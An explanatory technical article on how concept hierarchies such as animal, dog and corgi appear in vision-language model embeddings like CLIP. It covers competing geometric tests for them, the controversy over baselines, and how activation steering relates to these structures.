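# Concept hierarchies in vision-language model embeddings and how steering uses them

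## What are vision-language embeddings, concept hierarchies and steering?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that relates images to text. Some VLMs turn an image and a sentence into vectors, which are lists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and compare them. Others pass information from an image to a language model, which writes about the image. A vector that represents an image, a text or a concept is called an embedding. A concept hierarchy orders concepts from general to specific, such as animal, dog and corgi, and researchers have looked for that order in embeddings. Steering means changing a model's internal vectors while it runs so that the resulting text or image gains, loses or exchanges a concept.

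### How CLIP places images and texts in one space

The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which the AI company OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, whose outputs have the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. According to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, the training task was to predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets belonged to a given image.

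CLIP scores each candidate by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length plays no part. CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1, so all of them lie on a sphere and the cosine is simply the dot product. For a batch of N image-text pairs, with image embeddings x and text embeddings y, training raises the probability that image i goes with its own text:

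p_i = exp(x_i · y_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j / τ)

The sum runs over all N texts in the batch. The loss is the average of −log p_i over the batch, averaged with the same quantity computed from texts to images. The numerator of p_i draws an image towards its own caption and the denominator pushes it away from the other captions, which is why researchers call the method contrastive. The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. CLIP adjusts τ during training, and *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that it ended at 1/100.

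The same comparison lets CLIP sort images into categories for which it had no labelled training examples, which is called zero-shot classification. To separate dogs from cats, a user encodes the texts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the one with the higher cosine similarity to the image. Even a correct match has a low absolute similarity. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, used ImageNet's labelled photographs to measure an average similarity of 0.283 between an image and its correct class name, and 0.185 between an image and a random one. But at a temperature of 1/100, a difference of 0.098 makes one label e^9.8, or roughly 18,000, times as probable as the other.

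Zero-shot classification therefore ranks labels against each other. If a user offers the labels "corgi", "dog" and "animal" for a photograph of a corgi, all three are correct, but their probabilities must add up to one, so a higher probability for one leaves less for the others. The loss has no term that represents which label includes which. CLIP is also weak at very fine distinctions. OpenAI reported poor zero-shot results on telling apart car models, aircraft variants and flower species.

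### The modality gap

Although images and texts share one space, they occupy partly separate regions of it. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 captioned photographs with CLIP and found a distance of 0.82 between the centre of the images and the centre of the texts, for embeddings on a sphere of radius 1. They named this separation the modality gap. Embeddings of one modality also lie in a narrow cone. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between two outputs of CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 between two outputs of its text encoder. Compared with the 0.283 above, which comes from a different experiment, these figures suggest that two unrelated photographs tend to lie closer together than a photograph and its correct name.

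Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues argue that the embeddings from two untrained encoders lie in different cones and that the contrastive loss then preserves the distance between them. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of altered copies of the same handwritten digit. The two sets of embeddings overlapped at the start and, at a temperature of 0.01, separated almost immediately. A gap can therefore form without different starting weights, but an experiment with very small encoders and ten digits cannot show how much each cause contributes to the gap in CLIP.

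It is also unclear whether a smaller gap is better. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two attempts to narrow the gap after training that may have reduced performance. Mager and colleagues instead changed the loss so that it also contrasts images with other images. When they trained CLIP further with this loss, the gap shrank and zero-shot accuracy improved.

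The gap between image and text embeddings complicates the study of concepts. Subtracting the text embedding of "animal" from the embedding of a corgi photograph gives a vector that mixes the difference between specific and general with the difference between picture and text.

### From an image encoder to generated text

CLIP compares but does not write. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built a model that does, LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), by connecting CLIP's image encoder to an open language model, Vicuna. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches and produces a vector for each patch; together these are the visual features Z_v. A trained matrix W converts them into vectors of the same length as the language model's word embeddings:

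H_v = W Z_v

The language model receives these visual tokens and the user's question, and generates an answer. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone on 595,000 image-text pairs, then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 questions and instructions with answers. They left the image encoder unchanged throughout. The later LLaVA-1.5 replaces W with a two-layer network. For each patch, this network takes 1,024 numbers from CLIP's second-to-last layer and returns 4,096, according to *OnceSelect* (2026).

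The visual tokens are the language model's only source of information about the picture, so changing the encoder's vectors can change the generated text even if the language model and the question stay the same. However, LLaVA-1.5 uses patch vectors from one layer before the final embedding that CLIP compares with captions. Concepts may therefore be arranged differently in the shared space than in the vectors that reach the language model, and researchers have to measure the two separately.

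### Is-a hierarchies and their namesakes

In an is-a hierarchy, every instance of the child concept is an instance of the parent. Every corgi is a dog and every dog is an animal, so every corgi is an animal, but not every animal is a corgi. These relations usually come from WordNet, a database of English that researchers at Princeton University began in the 1980s. It groups synonyms into sets and links each set (the hyponym) to a more general one (its hypernym). ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, so vision researchers can look up the parents of each class there. WordNet is not strictly a tree, since it places dog under both canine and domestic animal. Lexicographers chose these links, and they did not base them on how things look in photographs.

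The literature also uses the word "hierarchy" for at least three other things. One is the relation of part to whole, such as that of a paw to a dog. Evidence about is-a relations may not apply to part-whole relations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists one study that found hypernym (is-a) relations encoded as directions in the language model LLaMA3 8B, and another that looked for part-whole relations in LLaMA2 7B and did not find them. The studies used different models, so their results are not directly comparable.

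Another is the relation between a caption and its image. A caption is more general than its image because a caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs, each of which shows far more than the caption mentions. But a model could place every caption above its image in this hierarchy without ordering animal, dog and corgi from general to specific.

Finally, "hierarchy" can refer to the sequence of layers in a network. Early layers of a vision model typically respond to edges and textures, and later ones to whole objects. An edge is a simpler feature than a dog, but it isn't a broader category that contains dogs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses "hierarchical" for what a network computes across layers and "ontology" for relations between categories.

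### Concepts as directions

A concept vector is a direction in a model's vector space that represents a concept. A simple way to get one for "dog" is to average the embeddings of many photographs with dogs and subtract the average for similar photographs without dogs. A classic example from word embeddings is that the vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for "king" plus a direction from male to female.

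The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version is hard to refute, and finding a direction for one concept is little evidence that the next has one. Even for arithmetic like the king and queen example, results depend on the test. GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and fewer than 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

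They also describe a version of the hypothesis in which a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a single direction, can measure a concept, and adding a vector can change it. One research group showed that these two claims fit together mathematically, but its proof covers only the last layer of a language model. At other layers, being able to measure a concept doesn't guarantee being able to change it.

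### Sparse autoencoders

Averaging photographs requires someone to decide in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate directions without labels. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another model, that is, on the internal vectors the model computes for its inputs. For an activation h, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

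The first line subtracts an offset b, uses the matrix W_enc to compute a score for each feature in a large dictionary, and adds a second offset b_enc. TopK then keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the directions of the few remaining features, each a column of W_dec. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h.

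Older designs kept z sparse by penalizing the size of the activations. As *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains, that penalty shrinks all activations towards zero, while TopK fixes the number of active features directly. Some variants, such as the one in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), also set negative scores to zero before the selection. Unlike the equations above, other variants build a hierarchy into the dictionary.

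For a photograph of a corgi on a beach, an SAE with k = 3 might keep one feature for dogs, one for sand and one for sea. The features come without names, so people name them, usually after looking at the images that activate each one most strongly.

How much such features reflect the model rather than the particular SAE varies from feature to feature. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the embeddings of four VLMs, including CLIP and the related SigLIP. When they repeated the training on SigLIP2 with different random seeds, the average similarity between the resulting dictionaries of 4,096 features was only 0.16. For the 512 most heavily used features, which accounted for about 99% of total activation, it was 0.92. The unstable features were rarely used, but the lower levels of a concept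 hierarchy may well depend on such features. The modality gap also reappeared. Almost all features responded only to images or only to text, so a single concept may need one feature for each.

### The basic steering step

Once a direction v for a concept is available, from averages or from an SAE, the simplest intervention is to add it:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer and α sets the strength. The model then continues from h' instead of h. If we steer LLaVA with the direction for "dog" while it processes a photograph of an empty park, we hope it describes a park with a dog in it. A negative α should weaken the concept.

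Pach and colleagues did something similar. They inserted an SAE after LLaVA's image encoder, gave the model a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a feature for pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. Their method sets the feature's value z_k to α, which replaces the reconstruction ĥ with ĥ + (α − z_k)d_k, where d_k is the feature's direction, so the size of the change depends on how active the feature already was. The language model also receives the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original vector, so it loses whatever the SAE failed to capture. That loss can be considerable. In one of their comparisons, an SAE with k = 20 recovered 66.8% of the variance in the activations.

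The pencil experiment needed only one direction, and no information about where pencils belong among writing tools or artefacts. Steering can therefore work in a model that has no concept hierarchy, and a hierarchy that is easy to measure in the embeddings may not improve control of the output. Whether the hierarchy exists and whether it helps control outputs are separate questions that need different evidence. The hierarchy exists if embeddings are arranged from general to specific by some geometric criterion that unrelated concepts fail. If it helps control outputs, knowing that dog lies between animal and corgi should let someone change "corgi" to "dog" in a description, or one breed to another in a picture, without changing anything else.

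## What would count as a hierarchy in an embedding space?

To test for a hierarchy, researchers take a tree of concepts, usually from WordNet, assign each concept a vector, and check whether the vectors meet a geometric condition. The vector for "dog" is either the average embedding of many dog photographs or the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Researchers disagree about which condition to use, and the same vectors can pass one test and fail another.

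A small example in four dimensions shows where the tests differ. The root, entity, is at the origin. Its children are animal and vehicle. Dog and cat are children of animal, and corgi is a child of dog.

| Concept | Vector | Length | Cosine with animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| dog | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 2.236 | 0.894 |
| cat | (2, −1, 0, 0) | 2.236 | 0.894 |
| corgi | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 2.449 | 0.816 |
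| vehicle | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The first coordinate carries what all animals share, the second separates dogs from cats, the third marks corgis and the fourth marks vehicles.

### Nested cones

One condition puts a cone around each concept's vector. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, require that every descendant j of a concept i lies within a fixed angle of it, and that the cones of two siblings j and j' do not overlap:

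angle(v_i, v_j) ≤ θ_level(i)

angle(v_j, v_j') > θ_level(j) + θ_level(j')

They prove that the subtrees below any two siblings are then disjoint, so every concept has exactly one parent. In the example, corgi is the descendant furthest from animal, at 35.3°. Vehicle is 90° from animal, more than twice that angle, so the two cones don't overlap. One level down, corgi is 24.1° from dog, and cat is 53.1° from dog, again more than twice the angle.

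The guarantee of a single parent does not fit all of WordNet, where dog, for example, has two parents. The room for cones also shrinks quickly if every concept has many children. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal show that a suitable arrangement exists if the half-angle shrinks at each level by a factor that is greater than 2 and at least the number of children per concept. With 25 children per concept and a half-angle of 30° at the top level, the half-angles at the next two levels would be 1.2° and 0.048°. This schedule is sufficient but not necessary, so a real model could meet the condition with wider cones. Other researchers train models to form entailment cones, often in hyperbolic rather than ordinary space, whereas the cones here only describe existing vectors.

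### Hierarchical orthogonality

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived a different condition from what a concept vector ought to do when someone adds it to an activation. The final layer of a language model gives each word y a probability proportional to exp(ℓ · g(y)), where ℓ represents the preceding text and g(y) the word. Adding α v_animal to ℓ multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by

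exp(α v_animal · (g(dog) − g(cat)))

A vector that stands for animal and nothing else should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probability of "dog" and "cat". The exponent must therefore be zero, so "dog" and "cat" have the same dot product with v_animal. Park and colleagues prove that if such a vector exists, every animal word has the same positive dot product with it and, for a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero. They set the vector's length so that the projection v_animal · g(y) / ‖v_animal‖² is 1 for animal words and 0 for the rest.

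The relation between a parent and a child follows:

(v_child − v_parent) · v_parent = 0

The difference vector, which represents what makes the child more specific, is orthogonal to the parent vector. Park and colleagues prove three further orthogonality relations. The vector for animal is orthogonal to the difference between two of its children, such as bird and mammal. The difference between animal and plant is also orthogonal to the difference between bird and mammal. The difference between animal and mammal is orthogonal to the difference between mammal and dog.

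The example satisfies all of them. Dog minus animal is (0, 1, 0, 0), whose dot product with (2, 0, 0, 0) is zero. Corgi minus dog is (0, 0, 1, 0), whose dot product with (2, 1, 0, 0) is also zero.

The equation has a consequence for CLIP that is easy to overlook. If two different vectors both have length 1, then (v_child − v_parent) · v_parent equals their cosine minus 1, which is always negative. Exact hierarchical orthogonality is therefore impossible between embeddings that CLIP has rescaled to length 1. It becomes possible only if researchers work with vectors of varying length, for instance averages over many images, or subtract a common centre first. Park and colleagues themselves transform the raw word vectors γ(y) before they measure any angle:

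g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

This step, called whitening, moves the average word to the origin and rescales the space so that words vary equally in every direction. Whitening affects whether two concepts are at right angles.

For categories with several members, Park and colleagues represent the category as a polytope, the solid figure whose corners are the members' vectors. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal applied both ideas to vision-language embeddings and required a concept's children to form a regular simplex, in which all corners are equally far apart. Two children form a line segment, and three form an equilateral triangle. Real siblings are rarely so evenly spaced. For example, dogs, wolves and whales are all mammals, but a wolf looks more like a dog than a whale does.

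The two requirements together need a minimum number of dimensions. A concept at depth l brings l + 1 constraints, one for itself and one for each ancestor, and its b children need b − 1 further dimensions to form a simplex. At the deepest level that still has children, this gives

d ≥ L + b − 1

for a tree with L levels below the root. The animal branch of the example, taken as a tree of its own with L = 2 and b = 2, needs three dimensions and uses exactly three. For WordNet, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal put the depth at 14 and the largest number of children at 25, so 38 dimensions are enough to meet the bound, and CLIP has 768. The bound depends on depth and branching but not on the total number of concepts, because separate branches can use the same dimensions. It removes a possible reason why the geometry could not exist in CLIP, but a random set of vectors in 768 dimensions meets it just as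 well.

### Hierarchical Angular Separation

A parent can be at right angles to all its difference vectors and still lie closer to an unrelated concept than to its own descendants. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, therefore proposed Hierarchical Angular Separation (HAS). For every concept u that has children, every descendant v of u and every off-branch concept w, it requires

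cos(v_u, v_v) > cos(v_u, v_w)

Off-branch concepts exclude u's ancestors, so HAS does not penalise dog for lying close to animal. Because few real embeddings will satisfy every such inequality, the paper also defines a violation percentage. For each concept u other than the root and the leaves, let s_u be the cosine between u and its least similar descendant. Then

HAS-Viol(u) = 100% × (number of off-branch w with cos(v_u, v_w) ≥ s_u) / (number of off-branch w)

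In the example, the threshold for animal is 0.816, its cosine with corgi. The only off-branch concept for animal is vehicle, and their cosine is 0. The threshold for dog is 0.913, and its cosines with the off-branch concepts cat and vehicle are 0.6 and 0. These off-branch cosines are all below the thresholds, so both animal and dog have a violation percentage of zero.

A third child of entity, toy, might lie at (2, 0, 0, 1), perhaps because many toys look like animals. Its cosine with animal is then 0.894, equal to dog's and above corgi's 0.816. One of animal's two off-branch concepts now violates HAS, so animal's percentage rises to 50%. Toy also falls inside animal's cone. But the equations between parents and children have not changed, and hierarchical orthogonality still holds everywhere. Toy minus animal is also orthogonal to animal, as it would be if toy were animal's child. Park and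 colleagues' full theory would exclude toy, since a non-animal should have a projection of 0 on animal and toy has 1. But the original example already fell short of that standard, because cat's projection on dog is 0.6.

HAS, conversely, can hold even when a general concept and a specific one have swapped vectors. If dog and corgi swap, animal still has the same descendants at the same angles, and the new dog is closer to the new corgi (0.913) than to cat (0.548). Hierarchical orthogonality fails, because the new difference vector (0, 0, −1, 0) has a dot product of −1 with the new dog. The swap does not affect HAS because cosine similarity is symmetric and HAS relies on the given tree to determine which of two concepts is more general.

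Nguyen, Ding and colleagues relax the threshold so that a few unusual descendants do not decide the result. They describe the new threshold as the 95th percentile of the descendants' similarities. Under a literal reading, a violation would count only when an off-branch concept is more similar than almost all descendants, so random vectors could not average more than 50% violations. But they report 76% for random vectors, so the threshold must be the similarity that about 95% of descendants exceed, which is close to the strict definition.

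### Distance from a root

The simplest condition orders concepts by how far they lie from some root point r:

‖v_child − r‖ > ‖v_parent − r‖

If r is the origin, hierarchical orthogonality implies this order. The parent and the difference vector are perpendicular, so the squared length of the child is the sum of their squared lengths. In the example, the lengths rise from 2 for animal to 2.236 for dog and 2.449 for corgi.

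Distance alone cannot identify a concept's parent, though. The vectors for animal and vehicle are equally long, so by distance alone corgi could just as easily be a child of vehicle. Nava and Wyart (2026) make a related point about word embeddings in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. In their idealised model of a tree, the strongest component of the embeddings varies only with depth, and later components separate the branches. The choice of r also matters. CLIP's rescaled embeddings are all at distance 1 from the origin, so ordering them by distance requires another reference point, such as the average embedding.

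### Are right angles evidence of anything?

Park and colleagues tested their theory on the language models Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. They estimated a vector for each of 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, all with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For most noun concepts in Gemma, words held out of the estimate had projections near 1 on their concept's vector, and random words had projections near 0. The difference vectors were close to orthogonal to the parent concepts' vectors.

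Golechha and co-authors objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such orthogonality appears almost everywhere. They got similar plots when they ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each filled with about a hundred unrelated objects, and when they used a random, untrained matrix of word vectors. Their explanation is that the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, so it is usually close to 0 when n is large. The standard deviation is about 0.022 in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 0.036 in CLIP's 768. Whitening also pushes the word vectors towards right angles, and can make them exactly orthogonal if there are at least as many dimensions as words.

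If animal, dog and cat were independent random vectors, animal · (dog − cat) would be close to zero, so a right angle between a parent and the difference of two siblings is not evidence of a hierarchy. But random vectors would not satisfy (child − parent) · parent = 0. Since child · parent would be near zero, (child − parent) · parent would be close to −‖parent‖², and for vectors of equal length the cosine between child − parent and parent would be about −0.71.

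The parent-child equation can also hold by construction for another reason, which Golechha and co-authors illustrate with invented categories. Suppose six letters have orthogonal vectors of length 1, with a, b and c called "bleggs" and a alone called a "lant". If the vector for blegg is the average of its three letters' vectors, its dot product with a and its squared length are both 1/3, so lant minus blegg is exactly orthogonal to blegg. (Their post defines blegg as the sum of the letters, which doesn't give this result, but the average is closer to what Park and colleagues compute.) The right angle arises because the parent's average includes the child's members, even though the categories are meaningless.

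Park replied with new baselines. In the first, he replaced each parent with a random one. The cosines were clearly different from zero, which he took as proof that high dimension alone does not produce the result. Lee and colleagues point out that this comparison is largely trivial because a child is nearly orthogonal to a random parent, so the test mostly confirms that the random parent's squared length is not zero. In the second baseline, Park shuffled the word vectors, so a child might consist of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent of those three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The orthogonality remained, as expected from the arithmetic of the bleggs.

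Park then split the words so that no word contributed to both the parent's and the child's vector. The real concepts stayed orthogonal, but the shuffled ones did not. This is much better evidence, because neither high dimension nor shared words can produce the result. It shows that the words used for mammal share a component with a separate set of animal words. The right angle itself may still be unremarkable, because if the vector for mammal is the shared animal component plus an unrelated deviation, that deviation will be nearly orthogonal to the shared component in 2,048 dimensions anyway.

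Park also found that one of the critics' own tests, a plot for the emotions sadness and joy, did not include an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, the cosine between the sadness vector and the difference of the two was 0.68, far from a right angle. The critics' argument about polytopes is harder to answer. A handful of random points in a high-dimensional space almost always form a simplex, so finding one does not distinguish a natural category from an arbitrary one. Park replied that the contribution was giving concept vectors a length, and he acknowledged that words are more dispersed around the corners than the theory predicts.

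Right angles can also arise from structure other than a hierarchy. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that, under certain training conditions, a model that recognises unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts must represent those concepts in orthogonal components. It also reports that CLIP, SigLIP and the vision model DINO partly have this structure. The concepts it studies form a grid in which any object can have any attribute, and no concept is the parent or child of another.

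### Random vectors and shuffled trees as controls

HAS also needs controls, because its violation percentage has no fixed chance level. If the vectors are independent and random, a concept with m descendants is more similar to an off-branch concept than to its least similar descendant with probability m/(m + 1), which is 50% for one descendant, 75% for three and 91% for ten. A violation percentage of 40% could therefore be poor for one tree and good for another, so researchers have to compute the chance level for the tree they use.

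Random vectors show how many violations to expect from the shape of the tree alone. A shuffled hierarchy keeps the model's embeddings and the shape of the tree but assigns concepts to the wrong places. This control matters because real embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, and some concepts lie close to nearly everything. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues measured 76% violations for random vectors in 768 dimensions but only 33% for CLIP's image embeddings under shuffled hierarchies. If CLIP were compared only with random vectors, that drop of about 43 percentage points would be mistaken for evidence of hierarchy, even though it also appears when the tree is wrong.

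Set inclusion can also help embeddings pass HAS. Suppose every image embedding were an independent random vector and each concept vector were an average of image embeddings. If animal is the average of n images and dog is the average of m of those same images, their expected cosine is about √(m/n), while the cosine between animal and an off-branch concept would be near zero. Random embeddings would then appear to satisfy HAS, at least when m is not too small a share of n. A shuffled hierarchy controls for this only if researchers recompute the averages after shuffling. Estimating parent and child from separate images, as Park did with words, would remove the problem.

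### What the criteria would allow in steering

HAS and nested cones concern angles, so they can help check where an edited embedding ended up, but they do not provide a vector to add. In the example, tripling the length of corgi changes no cosine and leaves HAS intact. But it changes corgi minus dog from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 3, 0), and adding that vector would strengthen animal and dog along with corgi.

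To generalise corgi to dog, a user has to subtract the difference between their embeddings, which can't be worked out from their distances to the root. Moving corgi straight towards a root at the origin shortens its vector without turning it into dog, and a model that rescales embeddings to length 1 would undo the change completely.

Hierarchical orthogonality supports a more specific prediction. For any activation h and any strength α,

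(h + α(v_child − v_parent)) · v_parent = h · v_parent

Adding the difference vector leaves the dot product with the parent unchanged. Exchanging siblings should also preserve the parent. In Nava and Wyart's example, steering from bird to fish should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that it is an animal. If the siblings formed a regular simplex, every exchange would cover the same distance, so the same steering strength could work for all of them. However, CLIP compares cosines, and these do change. Going from dog to corgi in the example keeps the dot product with animal at 4 but lowers the cosine from 0.894 to 0.816 because the vector becomes longer. The parent-child equation also doesn't limit how much the difference vector overlaps with concepts in other branches, so an edit that preserves "animal" could still introduce "toy".

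Park and colleagues' proof also does not let us infer control from geometry. They assume vectors that steer the output cleanly and prove that these must be orthogonal in certain ways, but they do not prove that vectors orthogonal in these ways will steer cleanly. The proof covers only the final layer of a language model, and orthogonality in LLaVA's image encoder does not constrain what the later layers do with an edited patch vector.

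## Do ordinary vision-language models have such a hierarchy?

CLIP and similar models learn from images and captions, without a taxonomy. Their embeddings still separate the branches of WordNet far better than chance, and general captions tend to lie closer to a common centre than specific ones. But a tree built from the embeddings alone often groups concepts differently from a human taxonomy, and the image and text encoders of the same model produce different trees.

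### The empty caption as a root

Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2024), in *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations*, looked for a hierarchy in the positions of captions. They expected general concepts to lie in the middle of more specific ones, because contrastive training draws "animal" towards dogs, zebras and fish alike. As the root r they took the embedding of an empty text, since an empty caption could accompany almost any image. The distance from r then measures how specific a text is. To test whether a text e is a more general version of another text e', they use the exterior angle:

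Ξ(e, e') = angle between (e − r) and (e' − e)

Someone travelling from the root to e would turn by this angle at e to reach e'. The angle is 0° if e' lies straight ahead and 180° if e' lies back towards the root.

Unlike cosine similarity, the exterior angle depends on the order of the two concepts. In the earlier four-dimensional example, with the root at the origin, it is 90° from animal to dog but 117° from dog to animal, so it can distinguish a parent from its child. Entailment cones require this angle to stay below a fixed limit, whereas Alper and Averbuch-Elor compare angles with each other. If a hierarchy satisfies hierarchical orthogonality exactly, every parent-child angle is 90°, which is too wide for a narrow cone, but comparison can still work because the angle to an unrelated concept can be larger, such as the 135° from animal to vehicle.

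Alper and Averbuch-Elor built a dataset called HierarCaps to test pretrained models, with 73,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing. Each image has four captions, ordered from general to specific. For example, one image has the captions "animal", "goat", "goat on island" and a sentence about a goat eating the leaves of a lemon tree. A language model helped generate the captions, and people corrected the test set. The researchers report that pretrained VLMs, without further training, clearly outperformed earlier models designed to learn hierarchies.

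They then fine-tuned the models on text alone. Each training example contains a general text e, a more specific version e' and a text e'' that contradicts e, such as "animal", "goat" and "portrait". The loss is

L = Ξ(e, e') − Ξ(e, e'')

so training turns "goat" towards the line from the root through "animal" and turns "portrait" away from it. This improved hierarchical understanding overall, and the models kept what they had learned in pretraining.

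These results concern a broader relation than is-a. For example, a goat on an island is a goat in a particular place, which is not a category in WordNet. The captions also get longer from one level to the next, so a model could order all four correctly just by placing longer texts further from the empty text. Alper and Averbuch-Elor also used existing tests of entailment between single words, where length is less of a clue. The comparison with earlier models is harder to interpret, because those models were trained from scratch and the pretrained VLMs may have done better because of their broader knowledge of images and language.

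### How well CLIP separates WordNet's branches

Nguyen, Ding and colleagues, who proposed HAS, measured violation percentages using ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and a WordNet tree of 1,375 concepts. They represented each class by the average embedding of its images, and each more general concept by the average over all the classes below it. They measured 375 concepts, leaving out the root and the classes at the bottom of the tree. Each has about 1,350 off-branch concepts on average.

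The relaxed threshold is the 95th percentile of the angles between a concept and its descendants, instead of the largest angle. For a concept with 101 descendants, this excludes the five with the largest angles. With 20 or fewer, the percentile is linearly interpolated between the two largest angles.

| Representation of the images | Violations, WordNet's tree | Violations, shuffled tree |
|---|---|---|
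| Raw pixels | 26.51% | 50.95% |
| Untrained CLIP encoder (ViT-L/14) | 27.88% | 56.80% |
| OpenAI's trained CLIP encoder (ViT-L/14) | 2.95% | 32.93% |
| Random vectors | 76.02% | 76.33% |

ViT-L/14 is one of the larger image encoders that OpenAI trained for CLIP. In its embeddings, about 40 of the 1,350 off-branch concepts violate HAS for a typical concept. Shuffling the tree and recomputing the averages raised the number to about 440.

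The first row uses no neural network. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues resized and cropped each photograph and treated its 150,528 colour values as a vector. Even so, WordNet's tree has only about half as many violations as a shuffled one. The paper doesn't explain why, but photographs of related things often have similar backgrounds and colours. For instance, many pictures of fish are mostly blue, and averaging hundreds of them would make this shared colour clearer.

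An untrained encoder preserves most of this order and adds none. Several other untrained encoders, including a convolutional network with a quite different design, all had between 27% and 30% violations. Some of the hierarchy in CLIP's image embeddings is therefore already present in the photographs, and training strengthens it considerably.

The result also holds with a different way of averaging and with a taxonomy other than WordNet. If each parent is the average of its children, with every child counted equally however many images it has, CLIP has 3.9% violations, compared with 34.5% for a shuffled tree. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird with its own taxonomy, the figures are 3.8% and 41.2%. SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2, two more recent models, show the same overall pattern.

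### What averaging contributes

When parents and children share images, even random embeddings can appear to satisfy HAS. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues measured this effect by replacing every image embedding with a random vector. The violation percentage was 1.19%, lower than CLIP's 2.76% in the same comparison, so the random vectors would have looked more hierarchical than CLIP.

They therefore split each class's images into two halves. They took the vector for the general concept from one half and the vectors for its descendants and off-branch concepts from the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Violations for random vectors rose to 76%, while CLIP's stayed at 2.76%. All figures in the table above also come from separate halves, although the paper's value for CLIP there differs slightly.

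Using separate halves does not remove the full effect of averaging, because the average corgi embedding is nearly the same in both. Suppose the averages of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had equal length and were at right angles to one another. The average of any m of them would have a cosine of 1/√m with each of its members and 0 with every other class. Even an arbitrary category, such as corgis, teapots and fire engines, would then satisfy HAS perfectly.

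Shuffled trees control for this because their nonsense categories are also averages of their members. Random vectors have no stable class averages for the two halves to share, so they are not a fair control, and CLIP's 2.95% should be compared with its 32.93% in a shuffled tree. Averages tend to be close to their members, which is probably also one reason why CLIP's violation rate in a shuffled tree is as low as 33%.

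Text embeddings offer a check, because the vector for "dog" can come from the phrase "image of a dog" instead of an average over breeds. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues found few violations at any depth of the tree for two trained text encoders, OpenAI's and one from the open-source project OpenCLIP. An untrained text encoder had far more. Without training, there is no reason for "corgi" to be near "dog", since a word's spelling is a poor guide to its meaning. Text embeddings therefore acquire the order only in training, and the paper proves for a simplified version of CLIP's training that they can acquire it from the images.

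The text comparison uses an untrained encoder, not a shuffled tree, so it doesn't show how closely trained text embeddings would fit a wrong hierarchy. But it shows that averaging over descendants cannot be the whole explanation.

### Explaining an image by a path through the tree

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal's conditions combine nested cones with hierarchical orthogonality, and they report that vision-language model embeddings support both. The evidence for the cones is weaker than that for HAS. The later paper, which the same three researchers wrote with a fourth, notes that the earlier one claimed to observe separated subtrees "without specifying how". The HAS measurements provide the missing method for angles between concepts, but they do not test whether a difference vector is perpendicular to the parent.

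The earlier paper also describes a practical use of the hierarchy, called Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit. It explains the classification of an image by listing the concepts on the way from the root to the class. For this, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal build a dictionary that contains the difference vector for each concept and its parent. If the root is at the origin, the embedding of a corgi photograph is roughly

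x ≈ v_animal + (v_dog − v_animal) + (v_corgi − v_dog)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving v_corgi. With a dictionary of whole concepts, the explanation would be the single entry "corgi", which is shorter but less informative.
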